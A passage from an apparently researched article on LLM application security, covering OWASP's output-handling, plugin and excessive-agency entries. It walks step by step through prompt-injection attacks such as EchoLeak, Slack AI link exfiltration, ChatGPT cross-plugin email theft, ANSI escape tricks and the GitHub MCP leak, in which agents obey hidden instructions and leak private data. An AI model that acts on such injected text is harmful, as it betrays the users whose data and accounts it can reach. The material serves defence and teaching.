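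OWASP's first draft in 2023 had a separate entry on inadequate sandboxing. The preventive measures in the 2025 entry on improper output handling do not include sandboxing, although that entry's first example is still model output entering a shell, `exec` or `eval`. Developers who follow only those measures could validate and encode all model output and still run generated code on their main server.

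Shell commands often do not need a sandbox, because the application can choose the program itself, start it without a shell, and pass the model's values as separate arguments. A semicolon in a value then can't begin a second command. As with parameterized queries, this protects only the values. Many programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, and some options make the program run another program, so the application still has to check each argument.

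### File paths and web addresses

A model's output can also cause harm even if nothing runs it as code. Suppose the issue-tracker assistant saves reports under file names that the model chooses. In a file name, `../` refers to the folder above, so a name containing it could make the application overwrite a file outside the reports folder. OWASP added this risk, called path traversal, to its examples in the 2025 edition. To prevent this, the application can generate file names itself, or work out the full path and refuse any outside the permitted folder.

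Server-side request forgery works similarly with web addresses. If the assistant fetches pages to summarise them, an attacker may get the model to supply the address of an internal service.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle to study this case, in which a model calls a tool that makes web requests. They tried five attack scenarios with seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models in the same application. The results suggest that the flaw lies in the application's architecture, while the chance of a successful attack depends strongly on the model. A developer could therefore switch to a more resistant model and see the attacks fail, but the flaw would remain, and a different model or a reworded attack could expose it.

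The fix belongs in the code that fetches the page. That code should accept only permitted hosts where possible, check the IP address each host name resolves to, and repeat the check after every redirect. Network rules can also keep the server from reaching internal services it does not need. A list of permitted hosts is impractical for an assistant that has to read the open web, so it relies more on the address checks and network rules.

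### LangChain's 2025 flaw: text that became a trusted object

In December 2025, LangChain disclosed a flaw in `langchain-core`, the central package of its framework. The package incorrectly treated data as one of its own objects. The flaw did not involve a model-written program or query.

Programs often serialize objects (convert them into text for storage or transfer) and later deserialize the text to rebuild them. LangChain marks its serialized objects with a key called `lc`. Two functions failed to escape ordinary data that contained the same key, according to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*. When LangChain loaded that data again, it treated the data as a genuine LangChain object.

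The most common attack route was through additional fields in a model's response. Prompt injection could make the model fill these fields with data that imitated a LangChain object. Certain streaming features would then serialize and reload the response without the developer asking for it. The false object could refer to an environment variable, where applications often keep passwords and access keys, and LangChain's old default settings allowed it to supply the variable's value.

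An attacker could also create objects of other types, but only from packages that LangChain already trusted. Creating these objects could have side effects such as network calls or file operations. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives a severity of 9.3 and lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the corrected versions.

Besides fixing the escaping, LangChain added an allowlist of objects the package may load, stopped reading secrets from environment variables by default, and blocked Jinja templates by default. These changes limit the damage from further mistakes in the escaping code. A later advisory in GitLab's database describes one such mistake, which could again let attacker-controlled data avoid escaping. According to the advisory, applications that first check incoming requests against a fixed format are unlikely to be exposed to the loading flaw it covers.

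The researcher who reported the 2025 flaw stressed, on the security company Cyata's site, that it was in the core package and not in one particular tool. A developer could avoid `exec`, write every SQL statement by hand and still have this flaw. Searching an application's own code for dangerous functions is not enough, because a framework may interpret a model's response before the developer's code uses it.

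### How common these flaws are

In 2023, Liu and colleagues made the first systematic search for code execution flaws in LLM frameworks. Their tool, LLMSmith, scans a framework's source code for chains of calls that lead from the functions developers use to dangerous ones. In LangChain, for example, it found a chain leading to `exec` from a feature for asking questions about data tables.

Across 11 frameworks, LLMSmith extracted 51 such chains in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7%. The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities: 19 allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers.

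Using only prompts, the group then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected. They succeeded against 17, with code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. Because of how the applications were selected, this one-third success rate is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. Some of the other 34 may also have been vulnerable, since a random change in the model's answer or a network restriction could make an attack fail while the flaw remained.

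In one of the newer studies, Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities from public databases, covering 230 open-source components used with AI. Five researchers examined the records and found only 41 in which the attack had to pass through a language model. In 20 of these, the application ran code or expressions from the model, and in seven it ran database queries. The remaining 14 involved tool calls, the display of output, or the way software parsed it. Just over half of the 41 were critical, a larger share than in any other set of vulnerabilities the researchers compared.

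*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found similar results. Among 295 GitHub security advisories for LLM-related packages, code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The study found no type of programming weakness specific to language models, which supports the view that developers are mostly repeating old mistakes with a new source of untrusted text.

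Published vulnerabilities are a poor guide to how many applications run model output unchecked. Vulnerability databases mainly cover widely installed packages. A company that writes its own function to run model-generated SQL unchecked, and later fixes it, will usually not publish an advisory.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them and confirmed 365 reproducible vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 required more than one tool. In one typical pattern, an agent searches for a software patch, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step looks reasonable, so testing the tools one at a time may miss the problem. Some agents are meant to run code, so the total depends partly on what the researchers counted as a flaw rather than a feature.

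The same experiment shows that a model's refusals can hide a weakness in an application. Wu and colleagues' first attack texts worked in 18.2% of attempts, while versions their software reworded to avoid refusals worked in 88.6%. A developer who tried only the obvious attacks could easily conclude that the application was safe.

Repairing these flaws automatically has also proved difficult. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agents and models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, on their collection. Sixteen of the combinations repaired no flaws in at least one category, and the difficult categories included generated database queries. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the software still worked, but not both. In the SQL example, a patch that refused every query would make the chat feature secure but stop it from working. Stronger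 models have appeared since the study, so its rates may already be out of date.

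## Model output rendered in browsers, email and terminals

The program that displays a model's answer is usually an interpreter, as a shell is, so displaying the answer can cause two kinds of failure. If the answer contains a script, the page may run it. If it contains an image or link whose address includes private data, that data leaves when the browser fetches the image or the user clicks the link, without any code running.

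### Scripts that run in the page

A web page can display an answer in either of these ways:

```
page.innerHTML   = answer    (the browser reads the answer as HTML)
page.textContent = answer    (the browser shows the answer as characters)
```

With `innerHTML`, any HTML in the answer becomes part of the page. Removing script tags does not make this safe, because an image tag can include code that runs if the image fails to load, and an attacker can name an image that does not exist. In the issue tracker, that code could read what is on the screen and edit issues in the employee's name.

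If an employee asks the assistant for a script and it runs when she views the answer, the risk is mostly to herself. The flaw is more serious when a stranger's text shapes an answer that somebody else sees, as when the assistant summarises a public bug report. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also warns about tools that preview generated HTML, since the preview may render unsafe content.

Using `textContent` has the same effect as HTML encoding, and either prevents the script from running. In one scenario in OWASP's 2025 edition, a marketing team uses a model to write email templates, and an attacker gets the model to include JavaScript that runs in some recipients' email clients. Most current email clients block scripts, so misleading links and remote images are probably the more common danger in email.

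### Addresses that carry private data

Most chat pages convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into HTML. Markdown has two ways to write an image:

```
![chart](ADDRESS?data=SECRET)

![chart][ref]
[ref]: ADDRESS?data=SECRET
```

A browser requests an image's address as soon as the image appears on the page. Suppose a hidden instruction in a bug report makes the model output a Markdown image whose address points to the attacker's server and includes a password from the conversation. The server logs each address that browsers request, so the attacker can read the password there, even if the image does not exist. Willison, in *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, calls this Markdown exfiltration. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

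HTML encoding does not reliably block Markdown images in model output. Markdown's brackets and exclamation marks have no special meaning in HTML, so encoding leaves them unchanged. If the application then converts the Markdown, the image still appears. Encoding the image's address doesn't help either, because it is meant to deliver the address to the browser intact.

If the application shows the whole answer as plain text, the page contains no image or link, but another program may still act on an address in the text. When people paste an address into a chat, Slack and Discord fetch it to show a title and a preview image. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a chatbot posting in such a chat could leak data without anyone clicking. Applications can switch these previews off for the messages they post to Slack.

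### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack:

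1. The attacker writes instructions that seem to address the employee and never mention AI or Copilot. The email gets past Microsoft's prompt injection classifiers.
2. The email repeats the instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. This makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asks about an everyday topic.
3. The employee asks such a question, and Copilot puts the email into the same prompt as internal material.
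4. Following the email's instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into the address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes external images and links from its answers, but its filter misses the reference style, in which the address is on a separate line. The image stays.
6. The browser checks the page's content security policy, which lists the hosts from which the page may load each kind of content. The attacker's server is not listed. The image's address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service that is listed, and includes the attacker's address as a parameter.
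7. The Teams service fetches the attacker's address, and the data arrives in the attacker's log.

The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything, but she did have to ask Copilot a question. Anything in the model's context could leak, including earlier chat messages and documents Copilot had retrieved.

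Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as fully mitigated, requires no action from customers and reports no exploitation. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that researchers could extract data from a major product, but it is not evidence that criminals did so.

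Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the scores differ because only Microsoft counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small effect on data integrity.

The organisations involved also classified the flaw differently. Ravia thought indirect prompt injection described it best. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as command injection, whereas the current record that GCVE reproduces uses a broader category for software that fails to neutralize special elements in "output used by a downstream component". This category is very close to OWASP's improper output handling. Prompt injection and improper output handling are both accurate descriptions, since the attack began with an injected prompt but would have leaked nothing this way if the page had refused to load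 an address written by the model.

### When a permitted host forwards requests

A content security policy controls which hosts the browser contacts, but not what those hosts do with the request. Ravia's published list of permitted image hosts has nearly 30 entries, some covering every site under a domain. Before the researchers found the Teams address, they used a SharePoint service that also fetched addresses on request. The SharePoint entry covered customers' sites, including any that an attacker might set up. The SharePoint attack was less practical because the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

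Bing was also on the list, and a year later researchers at the security company Varonis used it to get data out of Copilot's enterprise search page. Their report, *SearchLeak* (2026), describes an attack that starts when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains a prompt for Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image, and the page runs the prompt automatically.

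Copilot neutralized HTML in its answers by wrapping it in a code block so that the browser would show it as text, but only after the model had finished writing. While the answer was still arriving, the browser treated the image tag as HTML and requested the image. The request went to Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address to analyse the picture. An email title can be enough to do harm, because some services put security codes in the subject line. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824.

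Varonis recommends that security teams look for any permitted host that fetches URLs supplied by users. Finding them all is difficult for a company with many services, since each may have been built by a different team for a legitimate purpose. A shorter list of permitted hosts is easier to check, and the safest list contains only hosts that serve fixed files, such as the application's own icons.

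Browser policies don't help when the service itself makes the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent for users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might never appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's security software. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

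### Slack AI: a link that the user has to click

Slack AI answers questions by searching a user's private channels and all the public channels in the same workspace. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that someone inside the workspace could use Slack AI to steal text from a private channel they couldn't read.

In an example from PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a developer saves an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. The instruction tells the model to answer questions about the key with an error message and a link reading "click here to reauthenticate". The link leads to the attacker's server, and the instruction tells the model to replace the word "confetti" in the link's address with the key.

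When the developer later asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both messages. The model writes the link with the real key in its URL, and clicking it sends the key to the attacker. The answer cites only the developer's own channel, which makes the attack hard to trace.

Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that members are supposed to be able to search public channels. The reply did not address the link, which carried text from a private channel to an outside server. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack announced a patch on 21 August, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. The 2025 edition cites the case under excessive agency, although the data left through a link in the model's output.

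Copilot had a similar flaw earlier that year. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a clickable link. The attacker could hide the stolen text by writing it in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### Defences for a page that needs formatting

An application can avoid both failures by showing plain text in a client that does not preview addresses. However, users often want lists, code samples and links to sources, and each defence that allows them covers only part of the problem:

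| Defence | Script | Image that sends data | Link that sends data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML encoding before Markdown conversion | Stops raw HTML | No effect | No effect |
| Sanitizing after Markdown conversion | Stops it | Stops it if external images are removed | Stops it if external links are removed |
| Content security policy | Can block unapproved scripts | Can block unlisted hosts | No effect |
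| Link confirmation | No effect | No effect | Lets the user refuse |

The 2025 edition recommends a strict content security policy, but only as a defense against cross-site scripting. If a developer follows this advice by restricting only scripts, images can still load from anywhere.

Sanitizing works best on the HTML that the Markdown converter produces. Copilot's filter missed an image because Markdown has several ways to write one, but after conversion all of them are the same HTML element. For the issue tracker, the code could look like this:

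```
function show(answer_so_far):
    tree = parse_html(markdown_to_html(answer_so_far))
    remove everything from tree except paragraphs, lists,
           code samples and links
    for each link in tree:
        if link.address is not a page in the issue tracker:
            replace link with its text
        remove all other attributes from link
    page.replace_content(tree)
```

The application calls this function each time more of the answer arrives, so the browser never receives unchecked HTML. The function removes all images. If the assistant needs to show a chart, the application can store the chart and let the model refer to it by number, so the model never writes an address. The link check also blocks addresses that begin with `javascript:`, which some Markdown converters accept and which run code when clicked. The check would fail if the issue tracker had a page that redirected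 visitors to any address included in the link.

The assistant can then no longer link to outside sources. Amazon's Q assistant for business similarly stopped rendering links when Amazon fixed a leak in it, according to *Trust No AI*. Losing links would make a research assistant much less useful. It could instead show the user the full address and ask for confirmation before opening it, but the user may not recognise private data in a long address, especially if the model has encoded it. Confirmation is weaker protection than removing the link, though it may be the only practical option for a tool that has to cite the open web.

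In email, the application must do all this before it sends the message, because it does not control the page where the recipient reads it. Some email services load images through their own servers to hide the reader's location. Doing so does not protect data inside an image's address, because the service still requests that address.

### Terminal escape sequences

Many programmers use AI tools in a terminal, a window that displays text and accepts typed commands. The text sent to a terminal can include ANSI escape sequences, formatting commands that usually begin with the invisible Escape character and can change the colour of text, move the cursor or clear the screen. If a tool prints untrusted text unchanged, the terminal will execute any sequences in it.

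Attackers have known about terminal escape sequence injection since at least 1994, according to MITRE's *CWE-150*, its entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Interest revived when researchers found that language models could produce the Escape character. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* demonstrates the risk with a small program that summarises web pages. Instructions in a page made the model output escape sequences that changed colours, moved the cursor and cleared the screen.

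Some terminal escape sequences can copy text to the user's clipboard, and a command copied this way may run as soon as the user pastes it into certain terminals. Others create links whose visible text differs from their address. VS Code's terminal displays such links but asks the user before opening one. A sequence could also make Apple's Terminal look up an internet host name, which leaked any data in the name without a click. The effects vary between terminals, so a tool that seems safe on its developer's computer may not be safe on a customer's.

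Improper output handling fell to tenth place in the 2026 edition, but the entry covers more risks than before. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it now includes terminals and development environments that render escape sequences, and programs that automatically fetch resources named in model output.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal, did not filter escape sequences in the descriptions and results of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to LLM applications. The researchers built a tool that returned a description of the user's computers and used escape sequences to make one sentence white, so that it was invisible on a white background. The hidden sentence stated that Python downloads had to come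 from a particular server. The model read it and recommended the server to the user. An attacker who controlled that server could have supplied malicious software.

In another of the researchers' examples, the tool returns an instruction to send the user's environment variables to an attacker. The cursor then moves up two lines, and a report of a successful security scan overwrites the instruction on the screen. In both examples the dangerous text comes from the tool, so a developer who cleans only the model's answers would miss it.

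Forged text is particularly harmful in a request for approval, because the user relies on that text to decide whether an action is safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* describes such a flaw in versions of the AI agent OpenClaw released from February to March 2026. A malicious tool could put escape sequences in its title and change what the user saw in the approval prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026) describes a related flaw in Claude HUD, a plugin for Claude Code, where a folder name or the address of a code branch could forge prompts or write to the clipboard. Both records give low or medium severity scores, well below EchoLeak's.

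The simplest repair, as Trail of Bits explains, is to replace every Escape character with a harmless placeholder before printing. This leaves other control characters in place, and one of Embrace The Red's tests hides text using backspaces. Allowing only printable characters and chosen kinds of white space is safer, and MITRE rates this approach as highly effective. The tool can still add its own colours after cleaning the text. MITRE considers removing escape codes from a model's vocabulary less effective, because the model might assemble them from smaller pieces.

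Showing control characters in a visible form is usually better than deleting them. Embrace The Red's code prints Escape as `^[`, as the Unix command `cat -v` does. MITRE lists a flaw in an application that deleted escape sequences from a file name when it asked the user for permission, but kept them in the name it then used. The user could therefore have granted access to a different file from the one shown.

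## Plugins that accept unchecked input or lose track of authorization

A plugin also receives text from the model, but it acts on the text instead of displaying it, often with the user's permissions. In OWASP's 2023 draft, Insecure Plugins covered plugins that accept free text where a few checked values would do, and Permission Issues covered plugins that carry out a request without checking whose text led the model to make it. OWASP later merged the two entries as Insecure Plugin Design.

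### A weather plugin that accepts any address

In version 0.5, OWASP gives the example of a plugin that looks up weather forecasts. Its instructions give the model the start of a web address and tell it to add a query. The plugin then fetches whatever address the model returns:

```
function get_weather(url):
    return fetch(url)
```

The developer expects an address at the weather service, but the function does not require one. A malicious user can word a request so that the model returns an address on the user's own server. The attacker then learns the plugin's IP address, which helps in planning further attacks. The application also passes the fetched page to the model, so the attacker can put any text into the prompt, and that text may lead the model to call other plugins.

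The repair is to keep the address in the plugin's code and let the model supply only the city:

```
function get_weather(city):
    require city is in CITY_CODES
    return fetch(WEATHER_HOST + "/forecast?city=" + CITY_CODES[city],
                 follow_redirects = false)
```

If the model returns an attacker's address as the city, the check rejects it. A service that covers every village may have no complete list to check against. In that case, its plugin should limit the name's length and URL-encode it, because an unencoded `&` would start a new parameter that the developer never meant the model to set.

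OWASP recommends checking both type and range. Declaring a parameter as text achieves little, because the whole address in the unsafe version is also text. The plugin should accept a number of days only if it is a whole number within the forecast period.

The version 1.1 entry has an example in which a plugin accepts part of a SQL statement as an "advanced filter". Suppose the issue tracker's search plugin adds the model's filter to a statement that limits results to the employee's project:

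```
"SELECT title FROM issues WHERE project_id = 7 AND " + filter
```

The filter `status = 'open' OR 1 = 1` returns every project's issues because SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`. Replacing the filter with the checked `status` value from the earlier SQL example would prevent anyone from adding `OR 1 = 1`.

Developers had a practical reason to accept free text. As OWASP explained in version 0.9, plugin calls used up some of the limited text a model could process at once, and OpenAI advised developers to keep parameters few. If a plugin needs free text, OWASP recommends a second layer of typed calls that parses the text and validates each part. The parser for model-written SQL described earlier works this way.

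### How a web page got ChatGPT to hand over an email

Checking a call's parameters does not show what prompted the call. For example, a function that fetches the user's latest email may have no parameters, and the call looks the same whether the user or a web page prompted it.

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the consequences in ChatGPT, which had recently gained plugins. He had noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin without the user asking. He then looked for a plugin with access to private data and chose Zapier, which could read a user's email once the user had granted it access. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the attack:

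1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page. The attacker does not have to own the page, only to control some of its text.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to visit the page, and ChatGPT calls WebPilot, a browsing plugin.
3. WebPilot returns the page's text, which enters the prompt. The instructions tell the model to print nothing from the page and not to ask for permission.
4. The model calls Zapier to fetch the latest email and summarises it in 20 words.
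5. The model encodes the summary and adds it to the address of the attacker's server.
6. The model calls WebPilot with this address, and the request delivers the summary to the attacker.

*Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes the first working example Willison had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. For example, a page might change the firewall settings on the visitor's home router. The browser normally prevents the malicious page from reading the reply, so the main danger is requests that change something. With plugins, requests that only read data are also dangerous, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From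 Store*, because ChatGPT can send the data to the attacker.

As designed, WebPilot fetched the addresses it received, and Zapier used access the user had granted. But Zapier treated ChatGPT's call as the user's own request, a fault OWASP lists under Permission Issues. Zapier soon began requiring an authenticated confirmation. An ordinary confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to open it.

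Rehberger found the same weakness in other plugins, as Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports. He counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way for users to give one service access to their account on another. These were the most likely to act on a user's behalf. He sampled a few, and one of those he found vulnerable was Chat with Code. A malicious page could use it to steal a user's private code from GitHub and make all the user's private repositories public. OpenAI later removed it from the plugin store.

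### What taint tracing permits and blocks

Under Permission Issues, version 0.5 recommended four remedies:

- Require the user to authorize every action of a sensitive plugin manually.
- Call no more than one plugin for each user input, and clear any data from plugins between calls.
- Never call a sensitive plugin after any other plugin.
- Use taint tracing, which gives each call the lowest authorization level of any plugin that has supplied text to the prompt.

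Any of these could have stopped the email theft, although manual authorization would have worked only if the user had refused. Taint tracing is the most selective of the four. It takes everything in the prompt into account because an application cannot reliably tell which passage led the model to make a call.

OWASP did not define the levels. Suppose the developer of the issue-tracker assistant uses two: "public" for text that anyone could have written and "employee" for text from staff. An employee asks the assistant to read issue 2, which a member of the public submitted, look for a solution in the public manual, and close the issue if it finds one.

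| Step | Lowest level in the prompt | Level the call needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issue 2 | Employee | Public | Runs |
| Search the manual | Public, because of the bug report | Public | Runs |
| Close issue 2 | Public | Employee | Refused |

If the bug report contains a hidden instruction to close every issue in the tracker, the application refuses that call too, regardless of how the attacker words it. But the employee's legitimate request also fails. An issue assistant often has to make changes after reading strangers' reports, so strict taint tracing would limit it to reading and summarising.

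The developer can let the employee approve a refused call, which gives the call the employee's authority. The assistant then asks for approval of a change only when the prompt contains public text.

The rules against combining plugins block even more. If a sensitive plugin can never follow another plugin, the assistant can't close an issue after reading a colleague's notes, which taint tracing would permit. If each request allows only one plugin, the assistant can't consult a manual and use the issue tracker in the same request when they belong to different plugins.

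Taint tracing can also let private data leak. Suppose the employee asks about a confidential contract and then, in the same conversation, tells the assistant to read a public web page. Instructions on the page could make the model put details of the contract into a web address and fetch it. Fetching a public page needs only public authorization, so the call runs. To prevent this, the application must also track which text is private and block requests to outside servers once such text is in the prompt. Clearing plugin data between calls would also help, but the assistant could then no longer compare the contract with the page.

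### The remedies that remained in version 1.1

By October 2023 OWASP had dropped the rules that depended on what else was in the prompt:

| Remedy | Version 0.5 | Version 0.9 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and range-checked parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manual authorization for sensitive plugins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on calling one plugin after another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taint tracing | Yes | Yes | No |
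| OAuth2 identities, and API keys that identify the plugin route | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security testing of the plugin | No | Yes | Yes |

In version 1.1, OWASP still blamed much of the harm on a failure to track authorization across plugins, but no longer told developers how to track it. OAuth would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, since Zapier already had the user's permission. API keys that identify requests made through a plugin are more useful, because the email service can distinguish those requests from ones the user makes directly. The service could then refuse to let plugins delete messages, for example, but it still could not detect whether a stranger's web page was in the prompt.

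Manual confirmation is therefore version 1.1's main defence against cross-plugin request forgery. OWASP may have dropped taint tracing because plugin developers could not carry it out alone. The entry is about creating plugins, and a plugin normally receives only the call made to it, while the platform running the model has access to the whole prompt. OWASP may also have dropped taint tracing because of how much useful work it blocks.

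### The same faults in Model Context Protocol servers

OWASP removed the separate plugin entry in the 2025 edition, but today's tools still have both faults. Many applications now get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls the protocol the de facto standard. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and can run on the user's computer or on the internet.

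The Model Context Protocol's tool specification requires every tool to have a schema, a formal description of its parameters, and requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. However, the protocol's authorization specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes authorization optional. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety by itself, so these depend on the developers of each application and server.

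A tool can have a schema and still accept almost any input. Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to Markdown, had a tool whose schema asked for a URL as text, and its code checked only that the URL was not empty. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this flaw, CVE-2025-5276, as its main example. The tool has to read the open web, so a later patch refused private IP addresses and unusual address types rather than limiting the tool to one host. A user pointed out that attackers could still get around the check.

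The same researchers collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. In 43 of them, unchecked input reached a sensitive operation, which was a command in 27 cases. The paper's title calls such flaws "taint-style", a term unrelated to OWASP's authorization levels. Repairs changed 204 lines of code on average, and 4 of the 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable.

Shi and colleagues propose adding warnings to tool descriptions and having the model review each call before it runs. With GPT-4o, these measures cut the share of attack cases that succeeded from 64% to 0.13%. They could help users who can't change a server's code, but the server would still run any dangerous call the model made.

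To measure how common such faults are, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a snapshot of the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 for patterns that suggest a flaw. Kraishan then checked a sample of the findings by hand and corrected the totals for false alarms:

| Fault | Servers flagged | After correction |
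|---|---|---|
| Fetching an unchecked address | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Forwarding the caller's credential | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Command or code injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |

When a server forwards its caller's credential to another service, that service cannot determine whether the server or the caller initiated the request. A scanner can find this form of lost authorization in the code of a single server.

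The corrected rates are low, but they are closer to minimums than to best estimates because the correction removes false alarms without adding missed flaws. They also weight every server equally, although half of those in the registry have at most one GitHub star. Command injection makes up half of the vulnerabilities Shi and colleagues collected but is rare in the census, perhaps because researchers focus on popular servers and severe flaws.

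*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports live tests of 414 servers on the open internet in July 2026. The tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and server-side request forgery. Almost 92% of the servers had no OAuth authentication, but not all of these were necessarily insecure, since some may offer only public information and need no login.

Scanning servers one at a time can miss cases where text from one tool leads the model to call another, because these cases depend on how an agent combines the servers. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes such an attack on users of GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker posts an issue in a user's public repository. When the user asks an agent to look at the open issues, the attacker's text leads the agent to read the user's private repositories and copy what it finds into a public pull request.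 In a test with Claude 4 Opus, the agent revealed the user's salary and plans to move abroad. The client asked for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow".

Every GitHub call in this attack went through one server, so version 0.5's ban on calling a sensitive plugin after another would not have applied, and taint tracing would have worked only with a separate authorization level for each repository. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. This would stop the leak but also prevent an agent from copying a fix between two of the user's own projects.

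Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem with a server patch alone. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. The server blocks a call that contains one, although most users can override the block. The check could catch a stolen access key but not other kinds of private information, such as a salary.

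## Excessive agency as surplus functions, permissions and autonomy

In the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs described, the server's code worked as designed, and the damage depended on how much the agent could reach through it. OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers failures of this kind. Its 2025 definition, like the 2023 one, includes damaging actions that follow from a model's bad output, whatever caused that output. The 2025 edition adds a compromised agent in a multi-agent system to the possible causes.

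Suppose the issue-tracker assistant has a function that deletes issues, although employees only use it to look things up. It could delete issues for several reasons:

- An attack: a bug report contains a hidden instruction to delete all open issues.
- An error: an employee asks which issues are duplicates, and the model goes on to delete them.
- An ambiguous request: an employee asks the assistant to "clear" issue 2, meaning from her own list, and the model deletes it for everyone.

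A filter for hostile prompts might catch the bug report, but it would not flag either employee's request. Removing the delete function prevents the deletion in every case. The entry's central claim is that the weakness lies in what the application lets a bad output do, and that developers can fix it without knowing why the output was bad.

Whether a function is excessive depends on the task. An assistant that answers messages needs a function that sends email, but one that only summarises them doesn't, so a reviewer can't judge whether an application's agency is excessive from its tool list alone. This is hardest to judge for general-purpose assistants, because almost any function will be useful for some request.

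### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's three root causes of excessive agency concern different parts of an application. Functions determine which calls the model can make, permissions determine which requests other systems will accept from the application, and autonomy determines whether a call can take effect without anyone's approval.

In OWASP's example of excessive functionality, an agent only needs to read documents from a repository, but the developer picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Surplus functions can also remain from development if a team tries one tool and switches to a better one, but leaves the first available to the model.

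An application can have only the functions it needs and still have excessive permissions. OWASP describes a tool that only reads data but connects to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. A flaw in the tool could let the model delete records even though it has no function for doing so. An agent that recommends products could instead use an account that can only read the `products` table.

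An assistant can have excessive autonomy even when it needs all its functions and permissions. If users want an assistant to delete their old documents, it needs a delete function and an account that can delete. In OWASP's example, the tool deletes documents without asking the user to confirm. The safer version shows the user which documents it is about to delete and waits for approval.

### The mailbox assistant

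OWASP's main example is a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send messages. In version 0.5, a malicious email tricks the model into sending spam from the user's mailbox. In the 2025 edition, the email makes the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker, which is probably worse for the user. OWASP suggests three ways to prevent this, one for each root cause.

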